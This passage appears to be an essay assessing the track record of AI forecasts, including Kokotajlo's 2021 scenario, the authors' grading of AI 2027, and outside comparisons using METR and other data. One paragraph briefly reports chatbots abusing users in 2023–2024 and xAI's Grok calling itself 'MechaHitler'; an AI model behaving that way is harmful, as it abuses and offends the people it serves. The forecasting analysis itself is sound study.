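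Watkins did best when he assumed that people would have a machine slightly more advanced than those of 1900, such as a telephone that could reach anywhere in the world. He did badly on how people would live. He expected no insects, no traffic at street level, strawberries as large as apples, and an alphabet without C, X and Q. Alexander compares the alphabet prediction with Hanson's reasoning about ems. Watkins and Hanson both assumed that society would drop whatever was inefficient, but inefficient customs such as English spelling can last a long time.

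Eight out of 28 is a poor score, but it isn't clear what a good one would be. Nobody collected the expectations of other engineers in 1900, and most of them might have scored only two. Alexander himself says Hanson was right to choose Watkins as his example, because the other attempts were even worse.

### Kokotajlo's scenario of 2021

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story about AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* claims that he got it all right, then lists some exceptions. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, but Kokotajlo had expected this in mid-2024. AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in late 2022, three years before his date. The wave of AI-written propaganda he described didn't arrive. Kokotajlo has since accepted the last point. In a comment on the newsletter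 Second Thoughts, he wrote that his remark about disappointing AI propaganda referred to this scenario.

This is probably the best result of any scenario discussed here, but the evidence for it is weak. Scott Alexander gave the verdict while introducing *AI 2027*, which he had written with Kokotajlo, and the success of the first scenario was a reason to read the second. He gave a general impression with examples and didn't score every claim. A fair test would also compare Kokotajlo with other people who followed AI closely in 2021. If they expected much the same, the credit belongs to their shared view of the technology, not to turning it into a story.

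Kokotajlo's mistake about propaganda resembles Watkins's mistakes. Kokotajlo predicted what the models would be able to do better than what people would do with them. The chip restrictions are an exception, since they were a political decision and he got everything but the date right. Even so, readers have reason to trust a scenario's predictions about machines more than its predictions about society. This counts against Hanson's book, which is mostly about society.

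### How the authors graded *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*'s predictions about 2025 can now be checked, though it is too early to judge most of the scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), published in February by the AI Futures Project, which also wrote the scenario, concludes that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. At that pace, events that take two years in the scenario would take about three in reality.

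| Prediction for 2025 | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June | October |

The programming score was 72% when they wrote, so it rose by less than a fifth as much as they expected. Revenue was slightly higher than predicted. Progress in the length of coding task that models can complete was at 104% of the pace in the group's own model, but 66% of the pace in its published graph. The two figures differ because the graph contained an error.

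The group combined these figures by averaging within each category and then across categories. A simple average of the fifteen predictions would have been 75%, and their median was 84%, but the group thought these figures misleading because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power. It therefore chose the less flattering method, even though it was grading its own predictions.

They assessed vaguer claims more loosely, giving each passage a short comment such as "fairly accurate" or "seems correct" instead of a score. The scenario had AI coders taking instructions through office chat programs, and they decided that the spirit of this prediction was right even though such use was not especially common. They admitted that one correct passage had already been true when they published it, and that the race between American companies was closer than they had written, with a lead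 of zero to two months instead of three to nine. This matters to the story because OpenBrain's lead gives its committee time to hesitate.

The scenario included the claim that by late 2025 there would be no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when chatbots had abused their users. Then xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The claim excluded behaviour that users had provoked, and users were partly responsible here, so the group left open whether the claim had failed. On LessWrong, a reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* raised the more general difficulty that nobody can grade the claim that a model has good goals until something goes badly wrong. This makes the part of the scenario that decides whether humanity survives the hardest to check.

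*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) shows a better way to handle such claims. It grades major predictions from Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay, which forecast AGI by 2027. It rates three as on track, leaves two open, calls two too early to grade, and judges one clearly wrong, the prediction that freely available models would fade. It also states in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict, so that nobody can reinterpret a vague prediction later.

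### From two-thirds speed to five months ahead

By July 2026 the AI Futures Project thought 65% was too low and about 75% was closer. The scenario's takeoff fills the year 2027. If the whole scenario ran at 75% speed from April 2025, the takeoff would last from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. At 65%, it would last from late 2027 to mid-2029.

*AI 2027* depends above all on how much AI speeds up AI research, and progress on this measure was far below both figures. An article in Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the group's own numbers, it was at only 17% of the predicted pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied in the comments that the figure was so low mainly because they had revised their estimate of the starting point. To use invented numbers, suppose they had expected AI to raise the speed of research from 1.3 times normal to 1.5, and later decided that the true values were 1.1 and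 1.3. The speed would have risen by 0.2, as they predicted, but measured from their original starting point of 1.3, it would not have risen at all.

The newsletter's author accepted this and corrected the article. The explanation is reasonable, but it means that several people who studied AI progress full time made a different mistake: in April 2025, they overestimated how much AI was already helping. A randomised trial by METR later found that experienced programmers took longer over their tasks when they used AI tools. Experts can misjudge even the present, and a scenario that starts from their estimate carries the error forward.

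A comment on the same article makes the strongest case against reading much into any of these scores. The commenter argues that *AI 2027* contains two stories, one in which AI improves steadily until early 2027 and a second in which it suddenly takes over most office work. The commenter also argues that accurate predictions about the first are little evidence about the second. The two camps in the joint Asterisk essay would largely agree, since they expected much the same from the next few years.

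The forecasters' dates have also moved a good deal. They moved later during 2025. Then, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An update in August made only slight changes. The AI Futures Project (2026) published another on 10 November, and according to its title, the intelligence explosion will probably happen in 2027 "after all".

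The cause was mainly one report. *Quickly, There's No Time* relates that METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. The AI Futures Project calculated that, if this was right, this part of the story was five months ahead of the scenario. Lifland's median for an AI that can do all AI research moved from about 2030 to 2027. The post's author, thezvi, thinks this goes too far and puts the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below 50%. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate, and the lower end of that range would be much less dramatic.

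### What outsiders have found

No outsider seems to have scored the whole of *AI 2027* from scratch. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reused the authors' own estimate of two-thirds and added examples. It credits the scenario with predicting that AI agents would do much better at coding and research than at consumer tasks. For instance, shopping and browsing agents had struggled, while Anthropic's head of Claude Code said in January that AI was writing practically all of the company's code.

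In November 2026, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compared the *AI 2027* scenario with records of how people inside OpenAI used AI for real work. In those records, the length of task that AI could complete with 80% reliability grew far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or METR's tests would suggest. He argues that tests favour tidy problems with a clear right answer, and that real research is messier.

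Within a few weeks, one comparison found the scenario behind reality and another found it far ahead. METR estimated the overall speed of progress at Anthropic, while Naam looked at individual tasks at OpenAI because Anthropic hadn't released comparable data. Both could be right if AI speeds up research by doing a very large number of short tasks. But for the scenario to come true, AI systems must be able to carry out long projects alone, so Naam's measure is closer to what has to happen next.

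Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored ordinary forecasts from the same period as *AI 2027* against 18 months of progress. He compared several groups and included himself. Superforecasters, who have the best record on world politics, expected much too little progress. AI experts did better but also expected too little. The leaders of AI companies expected slightly too much, and a reader who assumed that what they promised in six months would take six to 18 would have done well. That range corresponds to 33 to 100% of the promised pace, so *AI 2027* erred in the same direction as the company leaders and by a similar amount.

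On some individual measures, the scenario did about as well as a survey of forecasters, or better. Like the scenario, the forecasters were too optimistic about the programming test, expecting a score of 88% by the end of 2025 when the actual score was 81%. But they underestimated the combined revenue of AI companies by about half, while the scenario's figure was nearly right.

None of this shows that writing a scenario made anyone a better forecaster. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also predicted faster gains on tests. *AI 2027* was written by people who already held that view, and their forecasts were bound to look good in a period when AI moved quickly. If progress had stalled in 2025, the same effort would have produced poor forecasts.

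More formal methods can fail just as badly. Another comment on the LessWrong copy of the grading quotes Alexander's review of a well-known model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which used trends in computing to estimate when AI would become transformative. The model was close on spending and chip prices, but one wrong assumption was enough to ruin it. It assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, when the true figure was about 200%. Over five years, the first rate gives a nearly fourfold improvement and the second about a 240-fold improvement.

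### What nobody has tested

There seems to be no study of whether comparing hypotheses about AI makes people better at forecasting AI. Carroll studied elections, Tetlock studied countries, and Phadnis and colleagues studied transport, all subjects where people had a lot of past experience to draw on. Their participants also considered different outcomes in a familiar world. People comparing ems with trained models have to imagine different machines and then a different society for each, and nobody knows whether the same biases would be stronger or weaker.

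Researchers could test this by randomly assigning a few hundred forecasters to read one AI scenario, several scenarios based on different hypotheses, or a plain summary of the same evidence, and then asking all of them about events in the next year or two. Sarma and colleagues complain that forecasters of AGI have hardly any settled predictions to learn from, and that nobody independent has checked the most influential models. This experiment would supply some of what is missing. But it would need questions on which the hypotheses disagree, and most of those won't have answers until human-level AI is much closer.
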